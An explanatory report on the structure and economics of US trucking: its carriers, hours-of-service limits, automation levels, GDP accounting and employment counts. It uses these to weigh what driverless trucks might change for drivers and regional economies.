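# Trucking in the US economy, and what fast automation of driving would do to regional economies

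## How is US trucking organised, and what would a driverless truck change?

Trucks moved about 11.27 billion tons of freight in the United States in 2024, more than 72% of domestic freight by weight, according to *ATA Releases Latest Edition of American Trucking Trends* (2025), a summary from the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main trade group. Over two million people drive heavy trucks, which have a gross weight of more than 26,000 pounds. New drivers usually have a high school diploma, a driving school course and a commercial driver's licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*.

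Several companies now build trucks that drive themselves on highways. These trucks could take over more of some drivers' work than others'. A driver who pulls a sealed trailer across three states does a quite different job from one who restocks filling stations around one city, even though both hold the same kind of licence.

### Who hauls the freight

US trucking divides mainly into for-hire trucking, in which a carrier moves other firms' freight for payment, and in-house trucking, in which a grocer, manufacturer or builder runs trucks to serve its own business. (The trade calls in-house fleets "private carriers".) For-hire trucking firms employed only 40% of heavy truck drivers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Wholesalers employed 12%, manufacturers 7% and construction firms 6%, and another 7% of drivers worked for themselves.

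Shipment size largely determines how for-hire carriers operate, according to *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), a study by the National Academies, the country's scientific advisory body. A truckload carrier takes a full trailer from one shipper to one receiver, then often drives empty to the next load. A less-than-truckload (LTL) carrier collects part-loads from many shippers, combines them at a local terminal and sends full trailers to a distant terminal, where it separates the loads for delivery. Parcel firms do the same with small packages, using sorting machinery.

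LTL carriers therefore need a network of terminals and a large stock of trailers. They spent 16.1 cents a mile buying trailers in 2025, the most of any sector in the American Transportation Research Institute's annual cost survey, *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026). Their long-distance drivers mostly shuttle between the same terminals and can predict when they will be home, whereas truckload drivers go wherever there is freight to haul and may be away for days or weeks. A driverless truck needs an approved route, so the fixed runs between LTL terminals look easier to automate than the changing routes of truckload work.

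The National Academies count trucking under 150 miles as local. This includes much of the delivery to shops and building sites, along with drayage, the short haul of shipping containers between a port or rail terminal and a warehouse.

The National Academies' figures for the relative size of the long-distance for-hire sectors come from the 2017 Economic Census and leave out parcel firms and the one-person businesses described below. "Specialised" freight needs particular equipment, such as tank trailers for chemicals or flatbeds for steel.

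| Long-distance for-hire sector, 2017 | Firms | Revenue | Employees | Employees per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truckload, general freight | 31,908 | $112.4 billion | 519,358 | 16 |
| Truckload, specialised freight | 11,729 | $50.9 billion | 217,654 | 19 |
| Less-than-truckload | 4,410 | $46.2 billion | 271,447 | 62 |

The National Academies estimate that only about one in five heavy truck drivers works for a long-distance truckload carrier. Yet most people picture a long-haul truckload driver when they hear about driverless trucks.

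### Small carriers and owner-operators

Under a 1935 law, the Interstate Commerce Commission controlled which firms could haul freight between states and what they could charge. Congress abolished most of those controls in 1980. Truckload hauling takes little capital to enter, and it became a business of thousands of small firms that compete mainly on price. In 2017 the four largest carriers of long-distance general truckload freight earned only about 15% of that sector's revenue.

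PitchBook's *Consolidation in Trucking* (2026), drawing on trade group figures, reports nearly 580,000 active carriers with at least one tractor, the powered unit that pulls a trailer. About 52.9% of registered carriers have a single truck, according to FleetOwner's *Trucking By the Numbers 2025 Overview* (2025), and the American Trucking Associations put the share with ten or fewer at 91.5%.

Those are shares of firms, not trucks. Carriers with 100 or more trucks make up 0.7% of firms, or roughly 4,000, and together they must run at least 400,000 trucks. So a few thousand buyers could use driverless trucks to move a good deal of the country's freight, whatever the small carriers decide.

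Many of the smallest carriers are owner-operators, independent contractors who own or lease a truck. A company driver, by contrast, is an employee whose carrier supplies the truck, trailer and load. Some owner-operators hold their own operating authority and find freight through brokers or directly from shippers. Others commit themselves and their truck to one carrier for a period, and that carrier finds the loads. The National Academies found that firms without employees, which are generally owner-operators, earned 16.5% of for-hire trucking revenue in 2013 and 20% in 2022.

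### One load, from factory to store

A load of paper towels might travel 1,000 miles from a factory to a supermarket chain's distribution centre, and from there to a store. The driver first inspects the truck and records any defects. Staff at the factory have already loaded a trailer. Truckload carriers tend to own more trailers than tractors, so they can leave trailers with customers and drivers don't have to wait during loading. The driver backs the tractor under the trailer, locks the coupling, connects the air and electrical lines, winds up the trailer's legs and then deals with the shipping papers. A flatbed load of steel would take more work, because the driver would usually stay for the loading and then secure the cargo with chains and covers.

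On the road the driver also buys fuel, keeps a log of working hours, avoids roads that prohibit large trucks and reports trouble to a dispatcher. If the truck breaks down, the driver walks back along the shoulder and sets out warning triangles. At the distribution centre the driver uncouples the trailer, gets a signature and leaves for the next load.

The paper towels finish the trip in another truck, mixed with other goods. A driver from the supermarket's in-house fleet takes them across town, backs up to a dock behind the store and perhaps helps to unload.

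A driverless truck takes over only the driving, which fills most of a long-haul driver's day. People or equipment still have to do the other tasks on this list. Flashing beacons may be enough to replace the warning triangles. In October 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates truck safety, cleared the way for driverless trucks to use the beacons under a five-year exemption. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that the autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision and that OOIDA, the owner-operators' association, questioned the safety of the beacons.

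Fuelling, inspection and emergency repairs are harder to automate. According to CDLLife's *USDOT inches ahead with nationwide Automated Vehicle deployment plan*, the US Department of Transportation has asked what research it needs on how all three would work on a coast-to-coast automated trip. One way to keep people near the truck is the transfer hub, a yard near a highway where a trailer is switched between a human-driven truck and a driverless one. In the paper-towel example, a driverless truck could cover the highway stretch without reducing the work of the supermarket's own driver.

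### Eleven hours in fourteen

Removing the driver would save a wage. It could also remove a legal limit on how long the truck may run.

FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* sets out the limits for drivers who carry freight. After ten consecutive hours off duty, a driver may start a shift and drive for up to 11 of the next 14 hours. Meals, ordinary breaks and long waits at loading docks all count towards the 14 hours. The waits frustrate drivers because most of them are paid by the mile. After eight hours of driving, the driver must stop for at least 30 minutes. Once the 11 or the 14 hours run out, the truck stays parked until the driver has had another ten hours off, though a driver with a sleeper berth may split the rest into two parts.

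A driver also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in seven days, or 70 hours in eight, until 34 consecutive hours off duty reset the count. Without a reset, a driver can drive for at most 70 of the 192 hours in eight days, a little over a third.

Federal regulators first limited truck drivers' working hours in 1937, to protect drivers' health and prevent crashes caused by fatigue. Before 2004 drivers could stretch the working day by logging breaks and waiting time as off duty. Since 2017 most carriers have had to fit electronic devices that log the truck's movement automatically, which makes logs much harder to falsify than they were on paper.

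At an average of 55 miles an hour, the 1,000-mile trip takes a little over 18 hours of driving. A lone driver does 11 hours, rests for ten and drives the remaining seven, which takes nearly 29 hours with the compulsory break. A driverless truck that stopped for one hour would arrive in just over 19. The lone driver covers 605 miles in a full day's shift, while a driverless truck that spent four hours a day on fuel, inspection and loading would cover 1,100. The carrier could therefore move more freight with the same expensive truck.

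That gain shrinks quickly on shorter trips. A 300-mile run fits inside one shift, so a driverless truck arrives no sooner. It can gain only by starting another run while a human driver would be asleep, which requires a load to be ready and a dock to be open. Carriers can already get around the limit on driving hours by sending two drivers, who take turns driving and sleeping in a berth behind the cab, but they have to pay both.

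Federal officials wrote the trucking regulations for human drivers. FMCSA has yet to complete the rulemaking that would settle how the hours limits and inspection rules apply to a driverless truck, according to Lockridge (2026), in *What DOT's AV Strategy Means for Trucking*. The national strategy that the Department of Transportation released in September 2026 sets out plans for such rules but does not change the existing ones.

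The limits on human drivers may also loosen a little. FMCSA is preparing two trials for 2027 in which drivers could pause the 14-hour clock or split their rest differently (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Hours of Service Pilot Programs*, 2026). In October, the agency published its plans for collecting data from participants (Garner-Bunch, *Rethinking the clock*, 2026). A driver who could pause the clock during a three-hour wait at a warehouse would lose less of the day, but would still have to sleep.

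### Driver assistance, observers and Level 4

News reports call several kinds of truck "self-driving", but only one kind operates without a driver. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the standard vocabulary. It defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), according to the roles assigned to the person and the system. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only briefly and does not change the driver's role.

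At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed at the same time, for example in a freeway traffic jam, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*. This driver assistance may make the work safer or less tiring, but the carrier still needs the driver. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must take back control when alerted.

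Level 4 is the level of automation that matters for jobs. *Automated Vehicles for Safety*, a guide by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, defines it in roughly these terms: the system does all the driving in certain circumstances, and nobody on board has to monitor it. If something fails, the system must bring the truck to a safe state without human help. For trucks, the circumstances are approved routes and conditions. Level 5 would remove that restriction, but Fong (2026) writes in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* that no one really expects it soon. A Level 4 truck can still request help from remote staff, so some human work may remain even when the cab is empty.

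The automation level describes how the system is meant to work, not whether anyone is in the cab. Companies test Level 4 systems with a safety driver or observer on board. Such a truck may drive itself flawlessly from Dallas to Houston and save no labour, because the carrier or the developer still pays a person to make the trip. If that person is there to take the wheel, the limits on drivers' hours presumably still apply. In the strict sense, a "driverless truck" is therefore a Level 4 truck with nobody on board who is responsible for driving.

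Developers have reached different points on this scale. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Aurora was already expanding commercial driverless freight in July 2026, with hardware designed to last a million miles. Its rival Kodiak had not yet begun driverless long-haul service in September. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), the company said its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe to run, was 93% complete and planned to launch by the end of the year. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would let Level 4 and Level 5 trucks run between states without a driver, either on board or remote. Fong notes that the bill has since become part of the surface transportation bill in Congress.

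### Counting jobs and counting output

Two official counts of trucking jobs differ widely, but both are correct. One is an industry count, which covers everyone who works for for-hire trucking firms, including mechanics, supervisors and people who load freight. The industry (officially "truck transportation", NAICS 484) had 1,471,300 employees in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Truck Transportation*. It had about 901,000 heavy truck drivers in 2025, roughly three in five of its employees.

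An occupation count covers everyone who does a given job, whoever employs them. The Bureau counted 2,235,100 heavy truck drivers in 2024, including those who drive for supermarkets and builders. The occupation count is the better starting point for studying the effects of driverless trucks, though an industry count helps show which other workers depend on trucking firms.

The National Academies found that 45% of heavy truck drivers worked in for-hire trucking in 2023, while the Bureau's figure for 2024 is 40%. Much of the gap arises because the National Academies used a survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, while the Bureau's total includes them. An employer survey would therefore not record a lost job if an owner-operator lost all work to a driverless truck.

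The American Trucking Associations put the industry's revenue at $906 billion in 2024, but that figure is not directly comparable with gross domestic product (GDP). GDP is a sum of value added, which is an industry's sales minus the goods and services it buys from others. Suppose a carrier charges $3,000 for a load and spends $1,100 on fuel, repairs and insurance. Its value added is $1,900, which covers the driver's pay, wear on the truck and profit. If the carrier instead passes the load to an owner-operator for $2,500, the two firms together report $5,500 in revenue for the same $3,000 job. Their combined value added is still $1,900, of which $500 comes from the carrier and $1,400 from the owner-operator, who has the same $1,100 of expenses. A supermarket's in-house truck earns no freight revenue, and its contribution to GDP is counted under retail.

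The same accounting would apply to a driverless truck. If the carrier stopped paying a driver $800 for that load and instead bought a driving service from a technology company for $600, its value added would fall from $1,900 to $1,300, because the $600 would count as a purchase from another industry. The price and the freight would be unchanged.

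## How much of US output comes from trucking?

For-hire trucking added $248.8 billion to US output in 2025, about 0.8% of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. The trucking figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP, and appears in the *Gross Domestic Product* series for truck transportation on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

That figure leaves out most of the trucking that grocers, builders and manufacturers do for themselves. Including it probably brings the total to just under 2% of GDP, though in-house trucking is much harder to measure. Some people cite larger numbers, but those measure trucking's sales or include things like cars and air fares.

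### For-hire trucking since 1997

For-hire trucking's value added has more than tripled in current dollars since 1997, when it was $77.1 billion. The whole economy grew at roughly the same pace, so trucking's share of GDP has stayed within a narrow range. It was about 0.9% in 1997 and a little under 0.8% in 2009, when the recession had left factories and builders with fewer goods to move. It reached 1.0% in 2022 and then fell.

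High freight prices explain the 2022 peak. Trucking's value added rose 12% that year in current dollars but fell about 10% in FRED's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series for the industry, which strips out price changes. Over the next two years, inflation-adjusted value added grew 6% while the current-dollar figure barely changed. (Both series are the September 2025 versions.) The share of GDP is therefore a poor guide to how much trucking the country uses. If driverless trucks made freight cheaper, trucking's share could fall even as trucks carried more.

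The official numbers also change after publication. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced revisions to all data from the first quarter of 2021 onwards. A later notice from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) lists the new source data, which include a Census Bureau business survey and tax return statistics.

The revision lowered trucking's 2024 value added by nearly 5%, from the $257.4 billion that FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* series showed in September 2025 to $245.5 billion. It lowered the 2023 figure by almost 4% and hardly changed those for 2021 and 2022. Before the revision, trucking seemed to have held steady after 2022. It now appears to have shrunk by 5% between 2022 and 2024 and recovered slightly in 2025. Comparing the new 2025 figure with the old 2024 figure would show a fall of more than $8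 billion, although value added rose by about $3 billion that year.

Revisions to older figures have been even larger. Land Line's *Government report highlights economic importance of transportation* put trucking's value added in 2016 at $150.1 billion and reported that its share of GDP had fallen from 0.9% in 1997 to 0.81%. The 2016 figure has since been revised to $164.9 billion, close to 0.9% of GDP, which removes most of that decline.

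Wages and salaries make up a little over 40% of this value added. For-hire trucking firms paid $106.2 billion in wages and salaries in 2024, according to FRED's *Wage and salary accruals* series. That total overstates the pay of employed drivers because it covers all the firms' employees, including mechanics and office staff. The rest of value added is employee benefits, some taxes, wear on the trucks, and profit. The national accounts treat a self-employed driver as a business, so an owner-operator's earnings count roughly as profit and are not in the wage total.

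### Trucks that belong to other industries

The US Bureau of Transportation Statistics measures in-house trucking in its Transportation Satellite Accounts, which rearrange the national accounts to show the transport that firms carry out for themselves.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) explains the method with a farm that sells wheat to a mill. If a for-hire carrier hauls the wheat for 10 cents, the standard accounts show 10 cents of trucking. If the farm uses its own truck, they show no trucking, only the farm's purchases, including 75 cents of petroleum products for its truck and machinery. The satellite accounts move 5 cents of that fuel to a new heading, in-house trucking, and leave 70 cents under farming. Statisticians have to split fuel, drivers' pay and other costs in the same way for every industry that runs trucks.

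Moving a cost from one heading to another does not change GDP. But the satellite accounts also add the depreciation of households' own cars, which raised GDP for 2024 by $506 billion, from $29.3 trillion to $29.8 trillion.

Air Freight News' *Transportation services contributed 6.3% to U.S. GDP in 2024* (2026) reproduces the latest results. In-house transport added $405 billion in 2024, or 1.4% of the enlarged GDP, and for-hire transport added $976 billion, or 3.3%. Besides trucking, the in-house total includes company aircraft and vessels, and the for-hire total includes airlines, railways, pipelines, city transit, couriers and warehouses.

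The 2024 results in that summary combine trucks with the other in-house modes, but older accounts allow an estimate for trucks alone. Trucks made up 81% of in-house transport in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP) Attributed to Transportation Modes (Billions), 2015*, and about 85% in the accounts for 2012. If the share was still in that range in 2024, in-house trucking added between $330 billion and $343 billion that year, a little over 1.1% of the enlarged GDP. Adding for-hire trucking's $245.5 billion brings the total for all trucking to between $575 billion and $590 billion. This estimate is rough because the shares are more than ten years old.

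The for-hire and in-house categories also don't match their names exactly. According to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *User Guide for the Transportation Satellite Accounts* (2024), the fleets of Walmart, Target, Home Depot and Amazon count as for-hire trucking when the companies employ the drivers directly, because these fleets are so large that the national accounts already place them there. A smaller grocer's trucks still count as in-house. In-house trucking also covers vehicles of every body type, including a baker's delivery truck, so it includes a good deal of work done without heavy truck drivers.

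In the 2015 accounts, in-house trucking nearly equalled for-hire trucking, at $138.4 billion against $143.0 billion. Earlier accounts had put it well ahead, at $153.2 billion against $132.1 billion in 2014, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Contribution of For-Hire and In-House Transportation to U.S. Gross Domestic Product* (2017), and $172.1 billion against $123.0 billion in 2012. The in-house figure fell by a fifth in three years while the economy was growing, and changes in data and method seem a likelier explanation than a real decline.

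The Bureau of Transportation Statistics warns on its *Transportation Satellite Accounts* (2025) page that earlier releases are not comparable with the current data. For example, its *Transportation Services Contributed 5.4% to U.S. GDP in 2020* (2022) put all transport at 5.9% of GDP in 2019, but a later release, carried in AJOT's *Transportation services contributed 6.7% to U.S. GDP in 2022*, put the 2019 share at 6.3%.

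Comparisons within one release are safer. In the latest release, in-house transport stayed at 1.4% of GDP every year from 2021 to 2024, while the combined share of for-hire air, rail and trucking rose and then fell back. A likely reason is that a grocer pays no freight rate to use its own trucks. When rates rise sharply, for-hire carriers' measured output rises with them, but the cost of running the grocer's fleet changes much less.

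### Why larger figures circulate

The most quoted large figure comes from the American Trucking Associations, a trade group that put trucking revenue at $906 billion in 2024, or 76.9% of the revenue of all freight modes. That revenue equals 3.1% of GDP, but the percentage is not trucking's share of output, because revenue also covers fuel and other purchases and can count a subcontracted load twice.

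Revenue and value added can also change at different rates. Trucking revenue fell by almost 10% in 2024, from $1.004 trillion, according to the American Trucking Associations. For-hire trucking's value added fell by less than 1% that year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same firms, but revenue and value added can change differently even for a single carrier. If diesel gets cheaper and the carrier passes the whole saving on to its customers, its revenue drops and its value added stays the same.

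A second large figure is 8.5%, the share of GDP in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation as a Share of GDP Measured as Final Demand*. Final demand means spending by the last buyer: households, government, firms that invest in equipment, and foreign customers, with imports subtracted. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Transportation Statistics Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists what goes into the total of $2,485 billion for 2024. Households spent $733 billion on motor vehicles and parts, $414 billion on fuel and other fluids, $103 billion on insurance, and $661 billion on services such as air fares and public transit. Government spending on transport added another $476 billion. (The report's text gives the share as 10.8%, but its own total divided by GDP of $29.3 trillion comes to 8.5%.)

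Very little of the 8.5% is trucking. When a truck takes cereal to a supermarket, the shopper pays for the haul as part of the price of the cereal, and that spending counts as food. The 8.5% includes a family's new car but leaves out most of the cost of hauling its groceries. It shows how much the country spends on getting around, but it can't be used to measure the trucking industry.

Input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, can produce another inflated number. In an example table in the satellite accounts' user guide, each dollar of for-hire trucking sold to final users requires $2.17 of output across all industries. This figure is also a sum of sales, so it counts the value of fuel twice, once when a refinery sells it and again in the price of the haul.

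The table below sets the measures side by side. The two rows marked "estimate" use the 81% share from the 2015 accounts.

| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | Share | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-hire trucking, 2025 | $248.8 billion of value added | GDP, about $31 trillion | 0.8% | Output of for-hire carriers and a few very large retail fleets |
| In-house trucking, 2024 (estimate) | About $330 billion of value added | Enlarged GDP, $29.8 trillion | 1.1% | Output of trucks and vans that other industries run for themselves |
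| All trucking, 2024 (estimate) | About $575 billion of value added | Enlarged GDP, $29.8 trillion | 1.9% | The nearest figure to trucking's full share of output |
| All trucking, 2015 | $281.4 billion of value added | Enlarged GDP, $18.4 trillion | 1.5% | An official figure for both kinds of trucking, from an old release |
| All in-house transport, 2024 | $405 billion of value added | Enlarged GDP, $29.8 trillion | 1.4% | Trucks plus company aircraft, railcars and vessels |
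| All for-hire transport, 2024 | $976 billion of value added | Enlarged GDP, $29.8 trillion | 3.3% | Trucking plus airlines, railways, couriers, warehouses and others |
| Transport in final demand, 2024 | $2,485 billion of spending | GDP, $29.3 trillion | 8.5% | What final buyers spend on transport, including cars and fuel |
| Trucking revenue, 2024 | $906 billion of sales | None that gives a share of output | – | What customers paid, including the cost of fuel and other inputs |

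The 2015 and 2024 rows come from different releases, so the rise from 1.5% to 1.9% is not evidence that trucking grew faster than the economy.

### What would happen if the trucks stopped?

Most other industries could not operate for long without trucks. Trucking's share of GDP does not capture this dependence because it measures only what trucking itself earns.

In the user guide's illustrative table, a manufacturer spends about 2.5 cents on trucking for every dollar of output, with about 1.3 cents going to for-hire trucking and 1.2 cents to running its own trucks. If for-hire freight rates rose by 10%, its costs would rise by little more than a tenth of a cent per dollar of output. The cost share is a good guide to the effect of a small price change like this. If no trucks came at all, the factory would lose all of its output, because it would run out of parts, or of room for finished goods,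 and its machines and workers would stand idle.

Dependence on trucking builds up along the supply chain. Trucks carry steel to the parts maker and parts to the assembly plant. With trucking at every earlier stage included, the same table shows that each dollar of manufactured goods sold to final users requires 2.4 cents of for-hire trucking and 3.4 cents of in-house trucking, more than twice the manufacturer's own use. A failure at any stage can stop the goods from arriving.

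Other modes could replace only part of trucking. Trucks already carry most domestic freight, and most shops and building sites have no railway siding or dock. Trucks also move 85% of the goods that cross the Mexican border and 67% of surface trade with Canada, according to the American Trucking Associations.

The loss from a trucking stoppage could far exceed trucking's own output. Two weeks of all trucking, for-hire and in-house, is worth about $22 billion of value added, while two weeks of output in the rest of the economy is worth about $1.1 trillion. If a two-week stoppage idled a tenth of that output, a share assumed here for illustration, the further loss would be about $110 billion, five times the loss in trucking itself. Stocks of goods would reduce the loss at first, and factories could make up some of the lost production later with overtime. A longer stoppage would do more damage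 per day, since stocks would be gone and more firms would have to close.

Driverless trucks would keep freight moving, so the cost of a trucking stoppage doesn't measure the risk from automation. That cost might become relevant if many trucks relied on the same software and one fault could stop them all. Automation would usually affect the price of freight and who earns the income from moving it, and trucking's small shares of GDP are more informative about those effects.

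Trucking's contribution to output is smaller than the value of the goods it carries, though industry advocates sometimes credit it with that value because the goods cannot move without trucks. In an example from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' FAQ, a mill buys wheat for $0.80, a bakery buys the flour for $1.00, and a shop buys the bread for $2.50. A carrier hauls all three loads, which are worth $4.30 in total. That total is higher than the price of the bread because it counts the wheat three times, first as wheat, then in the flour and again in the bread. The carrier receives $0.37 for hauling the three loads, and its value added is lower still because it has to buy fuel.

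The same reasoning would credit the full $2.50 to every other essential input, since the loaf also couldn't be made without the wheat, the oven, the electricity or the baker. Those credits would add up to several times the value of the bread. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics says in its annual report that access to transport is almost always necessary for economic activity but rarely enough to create it.

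## How many people work in trucking?

About 2.2 million people drive heavy trucks in the United States, holding roughly 1.3% of the country's jobs. For-hire trucking firms employ 1.47 million people, many of whom don't drive. The American Trucking Associations gives higher figures of 3.58 million drivers and 8.4 million trucking-related workers.

The table lists the main counts from smallest to largest. Most shares are calculated from the total of 170.3 million US jobs in 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026). The 3.58 million comes from a household survey that counts people instead of jobs, so its share is calculated from the 161.3 million people at work in 2024.

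| Count | Number | Share of US employment | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers employed by for-hire firms, 2025 | 900,880 | 0.5% | Drivers on the payroll of for-hire carriers |
| All employees of for-hire firms, October 2026 | 1,471,300 | 0.9% | Those drivers plus mechanics, loaders and office staff |
| For-hire trucking with the self-employed, 2025 | 1,701,500 | 1.0% | Employees plus people who run unincorporated trucking businesses |
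| Heavy truck drivers employed in all industries, May 2025 | 2,062,040 | 1.2% | Drivers on the payroll of any firm or public body |
| Heavy truck drivers with the self-employed, 2024 | 2,235,100 | 1.3% | Employed drivers plus self-employed ones |
| Truck, delivery and sales drivers, 2024 | 3,578,000 | 2.2% | Heavy truck drivers plus van drivers and people who deliver takeout food |
| "Industry-related jobs", 2024 | 8.4 million | About 5% | The trade association's total for trucking-related work in any industry |

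For-hire trucking has a slightly larger share of jobs than of output. It had 1,701,500 jobs in 2025, including the self-employed, according to FRED's *Employment for Transportation and Warehousing* series for trucking. That is about $146,000 of value added per job, compared with $182,000 in the economy as a whole.

### What each count includes

Many of the for-hire industry's employees do work that a driverless truck would not directly replace. In 2025 the carriers employed 98,480 people who move freight by hand, 56,870 mechanics, 40,580 supervisors and 44,960 drivers of light trucks, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

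In-house fleets now employ more heavy truck drivers than for-hire carriers. Vise (2025), in *Private Fleets Continue to Outpace Trucking in Driver Employment*, calculates that in-house fleets caught up in 2021 and had more than 65,000 more drivers by 2024. He adds that for-hire trucking still leads if self-employed drivers are included. He doesn't count parcel firms or warehouse operators as in-house fleets, because both are in the transport business. Parcel and local delivery firms employed nearly 110,000 heavy truck drivers in 2024, up from fewer than 30,000 in 2014.

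The 2.06 million figure covers employed drivers in every industry and comes from the Bureau's May 2025 survey of employers, as republished by the data site OfficeBlues. The widely quoted 2.07 million is the May 2024 result (2,070,480). *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers salary*, another copy of the survey data, confirms that number. The full count for 2024 is about 165,000 higher than the survey result. The gap is 7% of the full count, which matches the share of drivers the Bureau lists as self-employed.

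This full count of 2,235,100 is the best starting point for a study of automation, but it still needs narrowing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* includes tow truck drivers in the occupation, although their work is very different from hauling freight on highways, and excludes refuse collectors.

About 2.8 million people work for a for-hire carrier, drive a heavy truck for another employer, or drive one for themselves. This is less than the sum of the 1.47 million and the 2.24 million because about 900,000 drivers are counted in both.

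The American Trucking Associations almost certainly took its 3.58 million "professional drivers" from the household survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age* shows 3,578,000 "driver/sales workers and truck drivers" in 2024. That category includes many workers whom most people wouldn't call truck drivers. The bureau's *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers* lists 1,079,800 jobs for light truck drivers and 451,500 for driver/sales workers in 2024. Driver/sales workers include people who deliver takeout food in their own cars. Both groups need only an ordinary driver's licence and spend much of the day carrying things to doors.

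The 8.4 million figure is harder to interpret because the American Trucking Associations calls these "industry-related jobs" in its summary without listing them. If 3.58 million are drivers, the other 4.8 million are not, but for-hire carriers employ only about half a million non-drivers. More than four million of these workers must therefore belong to other industries, such as warehousing, retail or manufacturing, and adding the 8.4 million to those industries' totals would count them twice. The association's president, Spear (2025), went further in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describing a similar total of 8.5 million as people "working in the trucking industry".

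### How many drivers are self-employed?

The number of self-employed drivers is the least certain part of the count. The Bureau's 7% implies about 165,000 self-employed heavy truck drivers. Its figures for the for-hire industry suggest somewhat more, with 1.70 million jobs including the unincorporated self-employed and about 1.48 million employees on average in 2025. The difference is roughly 220,000 people, but some of them may drive vans or do other work.

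Tax-based figures from the Census Bureau are far higher. More than 587,000 trucking businesses had no employees in 2016, according to Land Line's *Trucking jobs reach an all-time high*. Assuming one person per business, the Census Bureau's *Number of Truckers at All-Time High* (2019) calculated that these businesses accounted for nearly 29% of the industry's workers.

Differences in definition probably explain much of the gap. The household survey counts people who have incorporated their business as wage and salary workers, so an incorporated owner-operator may not appear as self-employed. The Census figure can include side businesses and businesses that make local deliveries by van. If each of those 587,000 businesses had one heavy truck driver whom the employer survey missed, the national total would be about 2.6 million. That is a generous upper limit, but still almost a million below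 the trade association's figure.

### Pay, training and background

The median heavy truck driver earned $58,640 in May 2025, according to Wagedex, a site that republishes the Bureau's wage data. A tenth of drivers earned less than about $40,000, and a tenth earned more than about $79,000. These figures leave out the self-employed.

Truck driving pays more than most jobs that require as little schooling. In May 2024 the median driver earned $57,440, 16% more than the median for all workers. Delivery drivers earned $42,770 and people who load freight by hand earned $37,680, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The driving course takes three to six months at a community college, and a new driver then spends several weeks on the road with an experienced one. Drivers must also pass a physical exam every two years and take random drug and alcohol tests.

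Carriers usually add bonuses to the rate per mile, and some instead pay long-distance drivers a share of the revenue from each load. Annual pay therefore depends on both the rate and how many miles a driver can cover.

Official figures on age, sex and ethnicity mostly cover the broad category of truck, delivery and sales drivers, so they are only a rough guide to heavy truck drivers. The median age in that category was 45.6 in 2024, compared with 42.2 for all workers. About 29% of the drivers were 55 or older, and 7% were under 25. Among all workers in 2025, the shares were 23% and 12%.

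Women made up 7.6% of these drivers in 2023, according to Data USA's *Driver/sales workers & truck drivers*, although they hold nearly half of all jobs. Hispanic workers made up 23.1%, a little above their roughly 20% share of the whole workforce in 2025.

Ethnicity is a poor guide to how many drivers are immigrants, since many Hispanic drivers were born in the United States and many immigrant drivers are not Hispanic. Land Line's *New data shows a purge of truck drivers on the road* (2026) reports that the government said its new rules on English proficiency and on licences for foreign nationals could displace up to 200,000 drivers. That would be about 9% of all heavy truck drivers, which gives some idea of how much the industry relies on foreign workers. The figure is not a count of immigrants, because naturalised citizens can hold ordinary licences and many immigrants speak good English.

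The work is dangerous. For-hire trucking firms had 578 deaths at work in 2024, down from 626 the year before.

### The labour market in 2026

The number of heavy truck drivers on payrolls grew by 23% between 2015 and 2025, from 1,678,280 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2015*), while total US employment grew by 10.9%. Most of the increase in drivers came before the end of 2022, when for-hire carriers began to lose jobs because of a long freight slump.

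High freight rates after the pandemic drew in many new carriers and drivers. When demand weakened, there was too little work for them, and rates fell. For-hire employment dropped by more than 50,000 in 2023, largely because Yellow, a big less-than-truckload carrier, collapsed.

The slump was worse than the monthly figures had first shown. Each February the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises its monthly job estimates using fuller data. In February 2026 it cut its December 2025 estimate of for-hire trucking jobs by 46,400, to 1,466,900, according to FreightWaves' *Annual employment report revision shows huge decline in truck transportation jobs* (2026). Estimated job losses rose from 18,000 to 41,000 for 2024 and from 3,500 to 28,000 for 2025. These figures cover all employees of for-hire firms, though Land Line describes the people who left as truck drivers.

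Employment has since levelled off. For-hire firms had 1,462,600 employees in January 2026 and 1,471,300 in October, still about 7% below the peak of nearly 1.59 million. The 2026 figures could be revised in the same way early in 2027.

Meanwhile, the federal government has made it harder for some people to drive trucks by restricting "non-domiciled" commercial licences, which states issue to foreign nationals, and stepping up enforcement of the rule that drivers must be proficient in English. FleetOwner's *Lawsuit crisis surges as economy continues to dominate trucking industry concerns* (2025) reported that the English rules were already having measurable effects. Land Line points out that these rules cannot explain the whole decline in jobs, because more jobs disappeared in 2024, before the crackdown.

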